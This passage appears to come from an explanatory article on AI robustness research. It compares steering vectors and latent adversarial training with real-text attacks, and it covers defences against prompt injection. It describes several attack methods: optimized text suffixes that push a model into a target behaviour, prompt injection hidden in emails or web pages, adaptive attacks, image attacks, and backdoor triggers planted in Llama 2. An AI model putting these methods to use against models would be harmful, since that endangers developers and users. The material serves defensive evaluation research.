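Latent adversarial training (LAT) turns this idea into a practical method. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit Christiano and Hubinger among others for the idea. Instead of asking an adversary for a description, they alter the model's activations directly. They divide the network into its early layers f and its remaining layers g, and solve

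min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The adversarial training that makes image classifiers robust has the same form but adds δ to the input x. L is again the error and θ the weights.

Casper and colleagues point out that some activations can't arise from any real input, and regard this as an advantage. A failure that testers can't trigger with text may be easy to trigger by changing the model's activations, so training can remove it before anyone finds text that causes it. They weren't trying to protect the model from people who can alter its activations.

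The limit ε on the size of the change is essential because no model could pass a test that required it to behave well under every possible vector. Soft prompts in the unlearning audit, for example, made models output answers they had never seen. Casper and colleagues also kept each altered activation within the range the model had produced on the current batch of inputs. But they found the size of a change hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle, and a size limit doesn't separate the states that text can produce from those it can't.

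LAT's results varied by task. On an image classifier, its improvement in the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack was 68 percent larger than that of ordinary adversarial training. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1 percent. The researchers also planted eight triggers in Llama 2 7B and tried to remove them by further training on harmless text. LAT worked better than training with altered embeddings on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods strengthened the triggers. Neither method in the text experiments trained on attacks made of words, so the comparison was between two kinds of unreal input.

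Training on altered token embeddings has since become an established defence. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), it makes models considerably more resistant to attacks made of real tokens, and takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching for such attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that mixes in some real text attacks and takes about as long to run. Researchers still use LAT, and the version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) alters the embeddings and three deeper layers to push the model towards a particular harmful answer instead of any wrong one.

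It isn't obvious why training a model on altered embeddings should protect it against text attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove an upper limit on the error under attack of a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt. This limit falls when training allows larger changes to the embeddings. However, the attacker in the proof also alters continuous inputs, so the proof doesn't deal with the gaps between tokens, which are the reason for doubting that vectors and text are comparable. Fu and Wang's experiments are better evidence. They used the proof to modify the training, and on six real language models the new version gave a better balance between resisting text attacks and remaining useful.

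A developer who uses latent adversarial training (LAT) can accept many false alarms, meaning failures that no text could cause. Training the model to remove them uses extra computing time and may reduce the model's performance somewhat. Someone who claims that users can cause a failure needs stronger evidence, because a false alarm would make that claim wrong.

### Why steered activations almost never match a prompt

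Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt can give a model the same activations as a steering vector does. "Non-surjective" means that prompts don't reach every possible activation.

Part of the proof is a counting argument. There are finitely many possible prompts, and each produces one activation vector at a given layer and position, so these vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, as token embeddings are. For example, suppose an activation is a single number and the possible prompts produce only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If a researcher starts at 0.2 and adds a random amount between 0 and 1, the result will equal another prompt's activation only if that amount is exactly 0.3 or 0.7, which has probability zero.

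Real steering vectors aren't random, though. Researchers usually compute them from the model's own activations, for example by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on German text. Counting alone can't rule out that adding such a vector to one prompt's activation always produces another prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore build on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts never produce the same activations.

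Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights almost surely fall outside it. For instance, (θ² − 2)² is zero only when θ is √2 or −√2, and a random θ has zero probability of equaling either value. So finding one set of weights for which the two prompts' activations differ proves that they almost surely differ for randomly chosen weights. They also prove that a finite amount of training preserves this result, so it covers trained models as well as newly initialized ones.

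Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the function

g(θ) = ‖ r′(θ) − r(θ) − v(θ) ‖²

Here r is the activation before the researcher adds the steering vector v, and r′ is the activation from some other prompt. The paper constructs weights for which g isn't zero, so an exact match has probability zero. A researcher can still deliberately choose v so that the steered activation matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the paper proves that the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

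### Trying to recover a prompt from steered activations

Mishra and colleagues also tested three small models, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. For a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 1.28 million trials, while testing every combination would take about 10⁵¹.

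SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the model's normal answer. For example, one prompt asked how to get ahead quickly in a career. The steered model recommended sabotage, but the nearest tokens formed the original question, and without steering the model answered it by suggesting setting goals and building a network.

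The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it seems. After reading a single token, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 can be in only 128,000 states, so a steered activation is bound to match none of them. Later positions have far more possible states because the text before them can vary, and the model begins its answer from the last position. SipIt also assumes that the unknown prompt has the same length as the original.

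Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts. In one model, the prompts that best reproduced the behaviour caused by the steering vector produced activations farther from the steered ones than the original prompt did. This supports their claim that steering and prompting work differently inside the model, but it is also evidence that text can produce similar behaviour without matching the activations.

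### How much the proof rules out

The proof concerns exact equality between internal states. Adding a steering vector with a random direction and a length of one billionth almost surely produces activations that no prompt can exactly reproduce, yet the model will answer as it did before. The proof applies equally to this vector and to one that greatly changes how the model responds, so a developer can't use it to determine which failures text can cause.

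A prompt may only need to bring the model close to the steered state to produce the same output, because next-word probabilities change gradually as the activations change. For example, if a steering vector gives a Faroese greeting a probability of 62 percent and a prompt gives it 58 percent, a model that always picks the most probable word will write the same greeting both times. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can come to steered states for future work.

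The proof also assumes perfectly precise numbers. A computer that stores 2,048 activations at 16 bits each can represent about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ states. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10¹⁰²¹⁴ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a state at their last token. This doesn't make any particular steered state reachable, but it means "never" holds only for ideal arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding. Their experiments gave similar results on a version of one model stored at 4 bits per weight.

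The paper's claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour goes too far, since the proof shows only that no real prompt produces the steered activations. Its practical advice is still sound. Success with a steering vector isn't evidence that text can cause the same behaviour, and evaluators should report failures caused by steering separately from those caused by text.

Two different sets of activations can even have an identical effect on a later step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a result of this kind for a single attention head, one of the parts of a layer that carry out attention. The head's output is a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose token A has weight 1 and value 0, and token B has weight 1 and value 2. If a user adds a token with weight 2 and value 5, the output becomes

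(1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 3

A researcher could replace B and the extra token with a single altered token by steering B to weight 3 and value 4. The output would be the same, since (1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 4 is also 3.

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a condition on the model's weights, a steering vector with this effect exists. They construct the vector from a prompt, whereas a tester who has a steering vector needs to find a prompt. With the rest of the context held fixed, the vector works exactly for a family of states of the token that reads the context. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Zhu and Zhu don't prove that a vector could match a prompt's effect throughout a whole model.

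### A text suffix that makes a model answer in German

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) first computed a steering vector that makes a model reply in German. Akar then searched among real tokens for a suffix to the user's message that would bring the model's activations close to the steered ones. Akar compared the activations only at the few fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the reply, since these are the same in every conversation.

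The table gives the share of English prompts that got a German reply. In one test, Akar made a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts. In the other, Akar optimized a single suffix on 20 prompts and tried it on 30 new ones.

| Model | Separate suffix for each prompt | One suffix, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 96.7% |

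On Gemma, adding the steering vector itself at the same fixed tokens produced German replies to 27 of the 30 prompts. The separate suffixes produced German replies to 26, so text was almost as effective as the vector.

This is consistent with the proof by Mishra and colleagues, because Akar's suffixes changed the language by bringing the activations closer to the target, without reaching it. The target also covered only a few tokens, while Mishra and colleagues consider vectors added at every position.

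The thesis also shows that text may still cause a behaviour when a soft suffix stops working after conversion to real tokens. Akar optimized a soft suffix of free vectors for the same target, and Gemma answered in German for 93.3 percent of the prompts. When Akar replaced those vectors with their nearest real tokens, the model never answered in German. However, the direct search among real tokens had found working suffixes for 26 prompts.

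German is an easy case because anyone can get a German reply by asking for one. A suitable text was therefore known to exist, and the experiment only tested whether activations could guide a search to it. They did so rather well, whereas a search on Gemma that aimed for a fixed German opening sentence succeeded with only 36.7 percent of the prompts. But Akar's results for a second behaviour were weaker, so success with German doesn't mean that text can reproduce every steering vector. The shared suffix for the small Gemma model also worked on only 5 percent of prompts when Akar gave it to a larger model, so a string that works may be specific to one model.

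A harder test would use a behaviour that no known prompt produces. The developer of the customer-service model could also check each candidate string for an explicit request. If the string contains the words "answer in Faroese", the model is following an instruction rather than failing.

### Six attempts to defend a model with altered embeddings

If attackers can send only text, perhaps developers should train on text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches as defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads. The usual defence trains a model to ignore fixed text attacks, which are made by inserting a ready-made instruction into the data.

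For the alternative, the researchers added ten trainable vectors to each attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". A search of five or ten steps then adjusted them to make the model more likely to obey the hidden instruction, and the model trained on the result. The researchers tried each search length with the vectors in three places, which gave six set-ups. The last two columns of the table show scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

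| Training attacks | Search steps | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random places | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random places | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
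| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six set-ups beat training on fixed text. Longer searches made the model more secure but also worse at other tasks, in one case cutting its MMLU-Pro score almost in half.

The comparison is less damaging to altered embeddings than it seems, because Chen and colleagues tested these set-ups only against fixed text attacks, which are much like the ones the text-trained model was trained on. When attackers adapted their text to the text-trained model, it failed in 85 to 95 percent of cases. The six set-ups were not tested against such attackers and might have done better or worse. The set-ups also used short searches. The version of LAT in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 16 steps.

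Training on stronger text did work. Chen and colleagues had another language model refine each training attack over 240 attempts, and they changed the training objective so that it no longer tied the model to its old, insecure behaviour. The average success rate of three adaptive attacks fell from 89.6 to 10.5 percent, with almost no change in the model's scores on other tasks. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, which is expensive but feasible. The result supports using real text to train against this threat, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using text and how much from the longer search.

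### What outsiders can send

Whether the Faroese failure deserves attention depends on how people access the model. If they can send only text, the developer should treat the steering vector as a lead, search for text that causes the same behaviour, and try that text in the real chat window. This test is needed because the search may return a token sequence that typing doesn't produce, such as "hel" followed by "lo" when the tokenizer turns a typed "hello" into a single different token.

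If no tested string causes the failure, the conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. Attacks on Chen and colleagues' text-trained model succeeded only 1.8 percent of the time until attackers adapted to it. Searches that change one token at a time have also missed planted passwords of only two or three words. A developer who reports that text can't cause a failure should therefore say which searches failed and how many attempts each included. The tests should cover every way text can reach the model, since a model that reads web pages or emails receives text from people who aren't its users.

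Models that accept pictures let outsiders supply inputs that are closer to freely chosen vectors than text is, since an optimizer can adjust pixel values gradually. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits, roughly 70 times as many as 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Casper and colleagues list images among the known ways to make language models misbehave.

Still, a working soft prompt doesn't guarantee that a picture can have the same effect, because the part of the model that turns pictures into vectors can't produce every vector. To check, the developer has to optimize a picture, save it as a file and upload it in the normal way, since resizing or compression may destroy the effect. Chen and colleagues report that their defence, which was trained on text, also made a model resistant to adaptive attacks in images, although they hadn't designed it for that.

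If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can add the steering vector themselves, so the developer doesn't need to find a matching text before taking the failure seriously. Defences that work against text may not stop a steering vector. Mishra and colleagues report that a version of Llama 3 8B trained with LAT resisted one text attack completely but still failed in 91 percent of tests when they altered its activations. People with the weights can also retrain the model, so a developer who plans to release them needs to test what retraining can bring out.
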